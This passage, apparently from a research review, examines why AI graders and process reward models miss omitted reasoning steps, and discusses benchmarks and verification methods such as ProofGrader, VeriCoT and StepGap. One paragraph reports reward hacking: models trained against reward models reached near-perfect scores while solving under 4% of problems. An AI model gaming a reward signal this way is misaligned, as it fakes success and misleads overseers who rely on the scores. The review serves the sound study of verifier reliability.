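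False steps and unsupported steps share a single label, so we can't tell from the scores which kind the verifiers missed. Only the strongest of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could apply a strict standard of proof with reasonable accuracy.

### Too lenient and too strict

If graders simply overlooked gaps, they would err on the generous side. Some do, but the better ones make mistakes in both directions.

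Ma and colleagues combined their most successful settings into an automatic grader called ProofGrader. It gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and the marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93. ProofGrader over-credited 10.8% of solutions and under-credited 12.2%. These seem to be percentages of all 435 proofs, since they correspond to 47 and 53 proofs, and their sum matches the share of proofs on which the grader was at least two marks out.

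The researchers read 50 of the cases that ProofGrader had graded badly. When its marks were too high, it had often given credit for following the outline of the marking scheme or using advanced methods, even though a central claim was false. It also tended to treat fatal errors, such as a broken reduction to a simpler case, as minor lapses in justification. Giving six marks to the proof that assumes positive roots is the same mistake. When its marks were too low, it had sometimes deducted marks for omitting tiny justifications that the experts didn't require, or deducted marks twice for the same flaw.

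ProofGrader misjudges which gaps matter, and making it stricter or more lenient overall wouldn't fix that. A stricter grader would catch more broken reductions, but it would also require more unnecessary detail.

Gonzalez and colleagues found a similar pattern across subjects. In combinatorics, the models that differed most from the experts all gave higher scores. On a 0-to-1 scale, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted implicit steps in standard calculations, while the models required explicit derivations.

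A typical gap occurs when one evaluates an integral along the real line by closing the path with a large half-circle in the complex plane. Experts often state without proof that the half-circle contributes nothing in the limit. For 1/(1 + z²), the proof takes one line, which an expert reader would hardly need. On a half-circle of radius R, the function is at most 1/(R² − 1) in size and the path has length πR, so the contribution is at most πR/(R² − 1), which goes to zero.

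For z/(1 + z²), the same sentence is false. The function is now roughly 1/R in size, which the arc's length of πR cancels, and the contribution tends to πi. A grader that always demands the estimate is too strict about the first integral, but one that never checks it will accept the false claim about the second. Experts can be lenient here because they know, or can quickly work out, for which functions the contribution vanishes.

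Gonzalez and colleagues describe a graph theory problem in which omitting a condition seriously damages the proof. The problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane without crossing edges. The dual has a new vertex in each region of the drawing, including the outside, and a new edge across each original edge. If the original graph is connected, the regions of the dual correspond one to one to the original vertices. The models that tried the problem assumed this correspondence when they should have verified it, and they omitted the requirement that the graph be connected.

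Two separate triangles show why the requirement matters. Together they have 6 vertices and 6 edges and divide the plane into 3 regions, so the dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges. The dual is connected, so by Euler's formula it has 2 − 3 + 6 = 5 regions, which can't be matched one to one with the original 6 vertices. A reader who pictures only connected graphs will find nothing wrong with the argument.

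The experts often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a model glossed over a central derivation or assumed a convenient condition, such as that a graph is finite. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, model judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure instead. Two of the weaker judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were only about 0.16, so typesetting explains little of their leniency.

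### Does the grader know the standard?

Some disagreement between models and experts may come from missed gaps, and some from different standards for how many marks to deduct for a gap. Ma and colleagues' experiments help to separate the two by varying the information given to the grader. The table shows results for single runs of o3. A positive bias means the marks were too high.

| What o3 received besides the problem and the proof | Average error (marks) | Average bias (marks) |
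|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to the problem | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. A reference solution shows one way to fill the gaps, but not how many marks to deduct for leaving them open. When judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' test only had to decide whether a proof was correct, adding a reference solution made no significant difference.

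When Ma and colleagues replaced the original marking scheme with a new one, from the same model or a different one, o3's marks moved away from the experts'. The experts had used the original scheme as a guide, not a checklist, so even loose use of a scheme affects what graders penalise. Part of o3's improvement therefore came from knowing the experts' standard, not from checking the mathematics better. But without a scheme or a reference solution, o3 overrated the worst proofs, those with 0 to 2 marks, by 1.7 marks on average. A different view of acceptable gaps seems unlikely to explain all of that.

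Telling graders to apply the scheme strictly had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error fell from 1.34 marks to 1.23, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.10, and o3 began to mark too low. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong model can recognise when a different argument serves the same purpose as the expected one, while a weaker model is safer following the scheme strictly.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro hardly responded when they replaced the expert rubric with the course rubric. Its correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average difference from them rose from 0.13 to 0.14. They conclude that the model's own standard of rigour largely overrides the rubric.

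That may be right, but the experts graded only by the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course rubric perfectly should have moved away from their scores, so a small change is evidence that the judge failed to follow it only if the two rubrics would often lead to different marks. They may not for many problems, for instance when a proof uses no advanced theorem. Having experts also grade some of the proofs by the course rubric would show how much the marks should have changed.

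## Why are implicit steps hard for verifiers?

A grader that knows which gaps matter can still pass a proof that contains one. Researchers have suggested several reasons why language models do this. More than one could be right, and some apply only to certain kinds of verifier.

### Nothing on the page to check

A verifier can catch a false step by recalculating it, but a deleted step leaves nothing to recalculate. To notice that "60 − 15 = 45" is missing an earlier step, which multiplies 5 boxes by 12 pens to get 60, the verifier has to work out what a complete solution would contain and compare the two. That means solving at least part of the problem.

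Language models struggle to notice what is missing even when there is no problem to solve. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2 across poems, lists of numbers and code changes. Three of the models also had to find lines from Harry Potter that the researchers had added. On poems, all three scored about 99.5 at finding added lines, but only 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding deleted ones.

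Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on other parts of a text. Attention needs a position to draw on, and a deleted line leaves none. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker at each deletion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show where lines are missing and how many, which would help any reader. The researchers didn't test omitted reasoning steps, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

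*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a task closer to verification. Each judge read the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. The researchers measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical note without the flaw, so random guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the judges achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omitted fact.

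If omissions are hard to catch because they leave the judge nothing to check, giving it something to check should help. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of the complete notes. Asking for the same procedure in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both results support the explanation, but both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions.

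A clinical note is also an easier case than a proof, because the missing fact is in the transcript. A proof's missing step may not be written down anywhere, so a verifier that checks against a list of required steps has to derive that list itself. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a grader with a reference solution and marking scheme gave one Putnam proof 1 mark out of 7, because an inequality in it fails when certain numbers have an absolute value greater than 1. Without them, the grader called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7.

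If implicit steps are hard for verifiers because they have to reconstruct the derivation, better solvers should be better verifiers. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 papers by Tan, Chen, Krumdick and their colleagues as evidence that the two abilities are correlated, but that evidence is about errors in general. In Madiraju's test of judges, the largest model objected to fewer deleted steps than the smallest.

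People may have less of this weakness. According to Fox and colleagues, Biro and colleagues (2025) found that physicians reviewing clinical notes caught omissions about as often as outright errors. Perhaps physicians know what a note should contain and look for it.

### Filling the gap without noticing

A verifier that is a strong solver may instead fill in the missing step so easily that it judges the completed argument and gives the writer credit for a step the verifier supplied.

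In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a "gap-filling bias" of language-model judges. In their example, from a puzzle with numbered rules, the writer concludes from two facts that something is "Controlled" without citing Rule 5, which links those facts to the conclusion. A logic solver that used only the cited premises rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it.

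However, the puzzle states Rule 5, so accepting the step is reasonable unless the writer had to cite every rule. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may take the missing rule from the context or from their own expectations, and the example doesn't show which happened. If the puzzle had not included Rule 5, only a judge that relies on its own expectations would still have accepted the step.

The same paper describes the opposite mistake. Another step went from "A or B", "if A then not C" and "if B then not C" to "not C", which does follow. The solver confirmed the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected it. These are single cases that the researchers picked as illustrations, so they can't show how common either mistake is.

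Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that GPT-5.2 treated small gaps inconsistently when it checked formal proofs. In one proof, it accepted a step from "not not C, or not B" and "B", although the strict form of the rule needs "not not B" instead of "B". The proof had skipped the trivial step from "B" to "not not B". They compare the model to a teacher who marks a step as an error in one paper and gives full credit for the same step in another.

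Better evidence of silent repair comes from translation. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate students' proofs into code that Lean, a proof assistant, then checks. The translation was unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%), but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%). A common cause was that the system automatically corrected small errors, which Guo and colleagues had specifically wanted to avoid. These errors were mistakes rather than omissions, and the system was translating proofs, not judging them. But a judge that reads proofs in the same way would sometimes grade a better proof than the student wrote.

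No experiment seems to have tested directly whether judges do this. One test would be to delete some steps that are easy to derive and others that are hard. A verifier that silently fills gaps should object more often to the hard deletions, while one that doesn't notice gaps should pass both kinds equally often. Checking whether the missing step appears in the verifier's written reasoning would also help, though a model might fill the gap without writing it down.

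### Labels that reward reaching the answer

Process reward models (PRMs) may have learned from their training labels to overlook omissions. In the cheaper labelling method, Monte Carlo, a step's label is the share of a language model's continuations from that step that reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues introduced an automatic method of this kind in 2023 with a PRM called Math-Shepherd.

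Suppose the problem is "What is the sum of all real solutions of x² = 3x?" The solutions are 0 and 3, so the answer is 3. The table shows four possible first steps, with invented but plausible results for eight continuations of each.

| First step | Continuations that reach 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| x² − 3x = 0 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| x = 0 or x = 3 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| x = 3 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| x = 0 or x = −3 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |

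The second writer harmlessly skipped the factorisation and gets a higher label than the first, because skipping a step brings the solution closer to the answer and leaves fewer chances for a continuation to go wrong. Skipping steps therefore raises the label, even when the explicit version is just as sound.

The third writer divided by x and lost the solution x = 0. The sum of the solutions is still 3 without it, so the faulty step gets full marks. If the question had been "How many real solutions are there?", most continuations from "x = 3" would have answered 1, and the label would have been close to 0. The label depends on whether the omission changes the answer to the question asked.

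Some developers instead count a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds, and by that rule even the fourth step passes. A continuation can also reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as in the Olympiad-level cases in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), and a Monte Carlo label would count it as a success.

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, has human labels instead. A person who reads "x² = 3x, so x = 3" can mark it wrong whatever the final answer is. But human labels don't seem to have helped much with omissions. In PRMBench's prerequisite category, Llemma-PRM800k-7B, a PRM trained on PRM800K, scored 51.0 and Math-Shepherd scored 47.2, both close to chance. The gap was slightly larger on the whole benchmark, where they scored 52.0 and 47.0. Song and colleagues built PRMBench partly from PRM800K's training set, so the model trained on human labels may have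 had an advantage.

The best verifiers mostly no longer use either method. Later developers often had language models judge the steps instead. Zhou and colleagues mention one labelling pipeline that used about 17 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) from a language-model judge. They also describe ActPRM, a set of 663,000 examples whose labels come from several PRMs combined with an estimate of their uncertainty.

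Newer PRMs are much better overall, but they have improved less on missing premises. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B beats Math-Shepherd by 24 points on statements contrary to fact and by 13 on missing prerequisites. It is about ten times larger, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to its training labels. A PRM trained on labels written by a language model may miss the same errors that model misses.

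Labels can't be the whole explanation, because critic models and judges don't need step labels and miss omissions too.

### A habit of accepting

Many verifiers are too lenient in general. Song and colleagues measured this across all of PRMBench by calculating accuracy separately for correct and erroneous steps. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the share of erroneous steps that the verifier flags minus the share of correct steps that it flags. A verifier that ignored the content of the steps would score zero, however strict or lenient it was.

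| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Erroneous steps caught | Difference in flagging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 8.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 9.8 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 16.7 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41.1 |

ReasonEval-7B accepts almost every step, including nearly four in five of the erroneous ones. GPT-4o is also lenient, but less so. Skywork-PRM-7B tends to reject steps and catches the most errors, yet it is hardly better than the RLHFlow model at telling good steps from bad ones. Making a lenient verifier stricter therefore won't necessarily make it better. Skywork-PRM-7B's figures need caution, however, because its detailed results don't match its main ones.

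Fox and colleagues found the same thing with clinical notes. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several runs changed how often the judges objected, but didn't make them usefully better at identifying notes with omissions.

Some leniency is reasonable, because most steps are correct. Suppose one step in five is faulty, as in PRMBench's prerequisite category, and the verifier detects a slight oddity that is twice as common in faulty steps as in sound ones. The odds that the step is faulty double from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of one in three, so accepting it is still more likely to be right. A false calculation is much stronger evidence of a fault, but an omission may be only weak evidence, so even a fairly small bias towards acceptance could let most omissions through.

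A general tendency to accept would lower the catch rate for every kind of error, so it doesn't by itself explain why proprietary models caught a smaller share of the errors in PRMBench's prerequisite category than in the others.

Majority voting over repeated runs shows whether a verifier misses errors only occasionally. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B this way on the Olympiad-level solutions from *Hard2Verify*. In single runs, the model passed 78.6% of the sound solutions and found the first error in 18.0% of the faulty ones. Voting over eight runs raised these figures to 92.1% and 18.8%. It removed many of the false alarms but found almost no new errors, so for most of the faulty solutions, the model usually missed the error.

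Verifiers may accept a solution with missing steps because it is fluently written. *Reward Under Attack*, a study of how easily PRMs can be fooled, reports that leading PRMs reward text that sounds like careful reasoning and often miss deliberately corrupted logic. Models trained to maximise the PRMs' scores got nearly perfect scores while solving less than 4% of the problems. A solution usually reads just as smoothly after a step is removed, so a verifier that responds mainly to style is unlikely to catch the gap.

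Gonzalez and colleagues report an extreme form of leniency. Their model judges tended not to give a zero to anything coherent, even if it was irrelevant to the problem or consisted only of a neatly formatted error message.

### Checks that defend a verdict

Writing out reasoning should help a critic model catch gaps, but only if the reasoning affects its verdict. Zhou and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's failed checks of solutions collected by Zheng and colleagues, and concluded that the model often seemed to be justifying a verdict it had already reached.

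In one solution, a step simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The model went over the story again (there were 100 bandages and someone used 25) and accepted the step without redoing the arithmetic. Another solution described a rectangle of 4 by 5 yards as having a length of 4 and a width of 5. The model rejected this because the diagram didn't make clear which side was the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way.

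A check that only restates a step is especially bad at finding omissions. Restating "60 − 15 = 45" gives another true sentence but doesn't show where the 60 came from. To find the omission, a verifier would have to identify what the step depends on.

Zhou and colleagues could also change verdicts by altering the model's internal state at the blank line just before each part of the check. This suggests that the model already leans toward a verdict before it writes that part. But the written reasoning may still affect the verdict. After the change, the model also did the sum it had skipped, so the altered state may have made it check more carefully, and that check may have produced the new verdict.

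This is a qualitative analysis of one small model, and the published examples involve arithmetic and wording, not missing steps. The explanation would look much weaker if critics often began a check leaning towards acceptance, then switched to rejection after finding a gap. A fairly simple test would be to count these reversals on solutions with known omissions.

### Usable material hides missing support

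A model may also fail to question a missing premise because it has something to calculate with. Madiraju tested this with models solving problems, not judging solutions. He took grade-school word problems and added to each question a premise that the problem didn't support. Some premises supplied a number the model could use in its calculation, and others didn't. He also varied whether the premise was about a person in the problem or someone new, with 150 items for each of the four combinations.

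One item is about how much money Jones makes, but it gives no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that there was no financial information, so it couldn't determine the total. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The model could detect that the price was missing, but it used the price in the question without challenging it.

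The table shows the results for premises about a person in the problem. "Flagged" means the model stated that it couldn't answer from the information given. A response could both flag the problem and give an answer, or do neither.

| Model | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
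| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

With the premises about new people included, flagging fell by 8 to 30 points when the premise was usable, and the share of answers rose by 9 to 37 points. The drop in flagging was smaller for the larger model in each family, but it didn't disappear. A program scored the responses by looking for set phrases, and Madiraju checked only 40 responses by hand, so the sizes of these changes are somewhat uncertain.

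He concedes that the models may have done nothing wrong. Someone who asks "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3, what is the total?" probably wants the answer $42. That answer is correct if the premise is true, and nobody told the models to reject premises that weren't in the problem. The experiment shows that usable material makes models less likely to check, but it doesn't show that they fail to check when asked. Explicitly telling them to use only facts from the source would help separate these two possibilities, and he leaves that for future work.

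Two other results are harder to excuse. When the source was a passage about the Normans, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented premise. In a separate experiment with Gemma-4-E2B, Madiraju deleted or corrupted one intermediate value in a chain of reasoning. A corrupted value contradicts the problem, so accepting it isn't a legitimate conditional reading.

| Position of the value | Right answer after deletion | Right answer after corruption |
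|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

The model often recovered from a deleted value, and nearly always did so late in the chain. A wrong value was much more damaging, and the model flagged it only 34% of the time. So even a model with about 2 billion parameters can often fill a gap, but if a number is already there, it tends to use it.

If verifiers behave the same way, they should be worst at spotting missing premises when the writer has supplied a convenient result. In the pen problem that never states how many pens are in a box, "60 − 15 = 45" contains a number the verifier can work with, and the subtraction is correct. Gonzalez and colleagues observed something similar in proofs, where their judges rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems and marked solvers down for correcting a false premise.

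But Madiraju's own test of judges didn't show this effect, and the largest judge showed the reverse. Perhaps models look at the given material more critically when asked to judge than when asked for an answer. For now, the effect is much better established for models solving problems than for models checking solutions.

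## Does it help to write the missing premises down?

When a verifier fills a gap silently, no one else can check the premise it supplied. One remedy is to make the verifier write the premise down. We can then ask separately whether the step follows from the listed premises and whether those premises are acceptable. Software can often answer the first question, but the second is harder, and most of the methods below leave it to a language model or a person.

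### Translating each step into logic

VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, pairs a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with a logic solver. It keeps a list of established statements, which starts empty, and works through the reasoning chain in order:

1. The language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it can't, the step counts as untranslatable.
2. The solver tests whether the established statements contradict the formula. If they do, the step counts as a contradiction.
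3. The solver tests whether they entail it. If they do, the step passes and joins the list.
4. If neither holds, the language model proposes several premises, taken from the context or from common sense, and translates them too.
5. The system discards any premise that contradicts the established statements and joins the rest with "and".
6. The solver tests again. If the step now follows, it passes, and the new premises join the list with it. If not, the step counts as ungrounded.

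An optional next step has a language model judge each premise. For a premise from the context, the model checks whether the source text supports it. For a common-sense premise, the model only decides whether it is acceptable.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a document under which children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023.

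- "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." The list is still empty, so the model looks in the question and finds a premise identical to the step.
- "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." This needs a link between age and year of birth. The model adds one from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
- "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it entails this narrower rule.
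- "Charlie qualifies." This follows from the list with no further premise.

The assumption about ages is now written down, so a reader can check it. But it is too weak to refute a claim of "at most 15" in the second step, although Feng and colleagues write that the system would have reported a contradiction there. Someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so the step would only be ungrounded. To refute it, the solver would also need a lower limit, such as that anyone born in 2005 is at least 17 by the end of 2022.

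The table shows how often the final answer was right in chains that passed and in chains that failed. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles made of facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
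| Tax-law questions | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

A pass is strong evidence that the answer is right on the puzzles, but much weaker evidence on the other two sets. Only about 86 biomedical chains and 56 tax-law chains passed, so both differences could be due to chance. The puzzles state all their facts and rules in simple sentences, which probably makes the translation and the search for premises much easier.

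Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. When Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors and asked it to revise its reasoning, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, but the share of right final answers changed by about 2 points at most. In one case, the model got a tax-law chain to pass by deleting a remark that there "might be" jurisdictional implications, which the solver's language couldn't express. Deleting the remark was reasonable because the answer didn't depend on it, but the case shows that removing a claim can make a chain pass without filling any gap.

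### Premises that pass and shouldn't

The solver checks that a premise is consistent with the established statements and that it makes the step follow. A bad premise can meet both conditions. The inference "x² = 3x, so x = 3" shows the problem, although Feng and colleagues didn't design VeriCoT for algebra. Suppose the only established statement is that x is a real number with x² = 3x.

| Added premise | Consistent with the list? | Does x = 3 follow? | Does the problem support it? |
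|---|---|---|---|
| x is not 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| If x² = 3x, then x = 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| x = 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| For every real y, if y² = 3y, then y = 3 | No, because of y = 0 | Yes | No |

The first three premises would pass the solver's check. The first is a plausible assumption that the problem doesn't allow, the second is the trivial filler, and the third is the conclusion itself. Banning premises identical to the step wouldn't work, because in Charlie's case the question stated exactly such a premise.

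The fourth premise fails because it is general, and a solver that can handle multiplication would find the counterexample y = 0. This is Hitchcock's method of generalising the conditional and looking for counterexamples. It suggests that premises in such systems should be stated generally where possible, though doing so wouldn't help with "x is not 0", which is a claim about this x only.

A premise can contradict the source and still pass the consistency check, because the solver compares it only with statements already on the list. In one of the puzzles, a chain claimed that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything, although the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT reported the step as ungrounded rather than contradictory because the sentence about the rabbit was not yet on the list. The step still failed, but a false premise of the same kind could pass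 the consistency check.

In Feng and colleagues' tests, the judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the context and 84% to 93% of those taken from common sense. It rated about a fifth of the common-sense premises unnecessary for the step they were meant to support. The judge is a language model, so its ratings don't show how many premises are true. Even if the ratings are accurate, a chain that needs more premises is more likely to include an unacceptable one. If a chain needs five premises, each with a 90% chance of being acceptable, and errors are independent, the chance that all five are acceptable is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

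The judge also sees the step that a common-sense premise is supposed to support. The judge may need the step to understand the premise, but seeing it might also make the judge more likely to accept any premise that would justify the step. It would be useful to compare these judgments with ones made without showing the step.

The system gives a person a list of specific claims to review, though Feng and colleagues concede that it can't guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct. For a tax-law answer, checking "this rule applies to agricultural labour" against the statute is probably much easier than looking for an unstated assumption in a page of prose.

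### Showing the verifier only the premises a step uses

A less ambitious approach is to record which existing statements each step relies on, without adding new premises. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 number the facts in a question and then write steps that cite them, such as "#4 (by #1, #2)". To check step 4, they gave the same model only statements 1, 2 and 4.

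The test used six sets of problems, with 50 sound and 50 faulty examples from each. The prompt included two worked examples for the first row of the table and one for each of the last two rows.

| What the model saw | Sound reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, with every earlier statement | 66% | 48% | 57% |
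| One step, with only the statements it cites | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Checking one step at a time caught far more faults, but it also made the model reject a third of the sound reasoning. Removing the irrelevant statements mostly reduced those false alarms. Without the worked example, the average in the last row fell to 53%.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the numbers matter less than the design. A wrong citation can reveal missing support. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cited only the statement about April. The verifier rejected the step because it didn't cite the statement that gave the 0.81. The rejection is correct under the strict rule, although any reader of the full problem would accept the calculation.

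Ling and colleagues let a step use common knowledge without citing it, so the verifier still fills in those premises without writing them down. For example, a step may use the fact that November has 30 days, and the verifier is supposed to reject a step that gives November 29. The verifier also misses assumptions hidden in the meaning of a word. One problem asked how many pennies a girl had, and the model converted her quarters into pennies, as if the question were about the value of her money. The verifier accepted this because the arithmetic followed if "pennies" meant a unit of currency.

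Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, add the links between steps after the reasoning is written, so the writer doesn't have to follow a special format. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be if any were removed. They use a language model to identify these premises. The better models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o, found 89% to 98% of the links.

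The checker then examines each step alone for mathematical errors and compares it with its premises for logical errors. Finally, a program follows the links and marks any step that is sound in itself but depends on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error.

The table shows how often two models correctly labelled steps in solutions that reached wrong answers to grade-school problems. The reference labels come from OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and disagreed with 5 of its error labels.

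| Model and context | Correct steps | Mathematical or logical errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, linked premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, linked premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Both models improved, but mostly on accumulation errors, which the program finds by following links once the checker has caught the original fault. GPT-4o gained only 7 points on the original faults. The models' ability to notice that a step doesn't follow therefore improved less than their overall scores did.

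The method also produced more false alarms, especially on harder problems. For competition-level solutions with the right answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, which made it worse overall on these problems than with the full context. Missed links, which would make sound steps look unsupported, explain little of the drop in the grade-school test, where Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on correct steps was almost as low with the reference links (90.2%) as with its own (88.8%).

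This method links only premises that are already written, so it can't supply a missing one. For "x² = 3x, so x = 3", the only premise it can link is x² = 3x. That may still help by removing surrounding text that could distract the checker from the faulty inference, but the checker still has to find the missing solution, x = 0. Neither Ling and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues report separate results for omissions, so we don't know how much premise linking helps with them.

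### Flagging a gap instead of filling it

When a model answers questions from documents, the acceptable premises are easier to define, because each claim should have support in a retrieved text. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, use this to sort unsupported steps into three types, each with its own repair:

- Contradicted claim: the evidence conflicts with the step, or the step asks about the wrong thing. The model should retract it.
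- Irrelevant evidence: the retrieved text is about something else. The model should search again.
- Missing bridge: the text is relevant but doesn't entail the claim. The model should search for the connecting fact.

The StepGap checker has five stages. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, handles the first three, and a much smaller model trained to decide whether one sentence entails another handles the last two.

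1. Is the step about the right person or thing, and the right relation? If not, the label is "contradicted claim".
2. If the step states that the answer can't be determined, is that justified? If not, the label is again "contradicted claim".
3. Is the retrieved text about the right person or thing? If not, the label is "irrelevant evidence". If so, the model looks for a short supporting quotation.
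4. Does the quotation entail the claim? If it contradicts the claim, the label is "contradicted claim". If it does neither, the label is "missing bridge".
5. If a final answer has no quotation to support it, does evidence from an earlier step entail it? If not, the label is "irrelevant evidence".

One question is whether Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and Elfie Pertramer were from the same country. Kuhn was born in Germany. The chain describes him as a British physicist and Pertramer as a German actress, and concludes that they were from different countries. StepGap passed the two descriptions and labelled the conclusion a missing bridge, because "British physicist" doesn't entail that Kuhn came from Britain.

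A system that fills gaps could easily get this wrong. The premise "A British physicist comes from Britain" sounds like common sense, contradicts nothing in the chain and makes the conclusion follow, so it would pass VeriCoT's solver, and perhaps its judge too. StepGap avoids the mistake by accepting a premise only after a search finds support for it.

There is little evidence that StepGap works well. Two annotators labelled 181 steps from 82 questions. The published percentages correspond to StepGap catching 76 of 104 gaps with 31 false alarms. A version that used GPT-4.1-mini for every stage caught 74 with 33 false alarms, so the two are practically equal. The balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on steps with and without gaps) that Ji and colleagues report, 60.6% for StepGap and 44.4% for the other version, don't fit the published precision and recall, which imply about 66%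 and 64%.

Only 9 of the 181 steps were truly missing bridges, and the annotators agreed least on this type. The test therefore shows very little about how well StepGap finds missing premises.

Ji and colleagues argue that a checker made only of a language model ends up giving nearly every step the same label. With GPT-5-mini at every stage, the checker did label 87.8% of the steps "irrelevant evidence" and never used the other two gap labels. In their example, it rejected a sound step because it found no exact quotation. But the GPT-4.1-mini version used the labels in almost the same proportions as StepGap did (39.2% "irrelevant evidence" compared with 38.1%, and 5.0% "missing bridge" compared with 6.1%). The problem therefore seems to be how GPT-5-mini applied the instructions, not language-model checkers as such.

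In another published example, StepGap accepts a step with a missing bridge. The question is how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse handled in 2012, and the evidence states that "the terminal handled 294,000 passengers". The step needs the premise that all of those passengers flew with that airline, but the small entailment model passed it without that premise. Ji and colleagues count this as correct, explaining that only one commercial airline operates from the terminal. That explanation is the missing bridge, and it isn't in the evidence they quote.

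A stricter format would make the model state such premises. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) requires every step to be a single statement that links two things by one relation, such as "Kuhn, born in, Germany". A separate verifier checks that the documents support both things and the relation before the model may continue. The researchers first applied the same requirement to three existing question sets and found no fully supported path to the answer for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the set. Some of those questions probably rely on an unstated link, while for others the language model that extracted the statements may have missed a statement.

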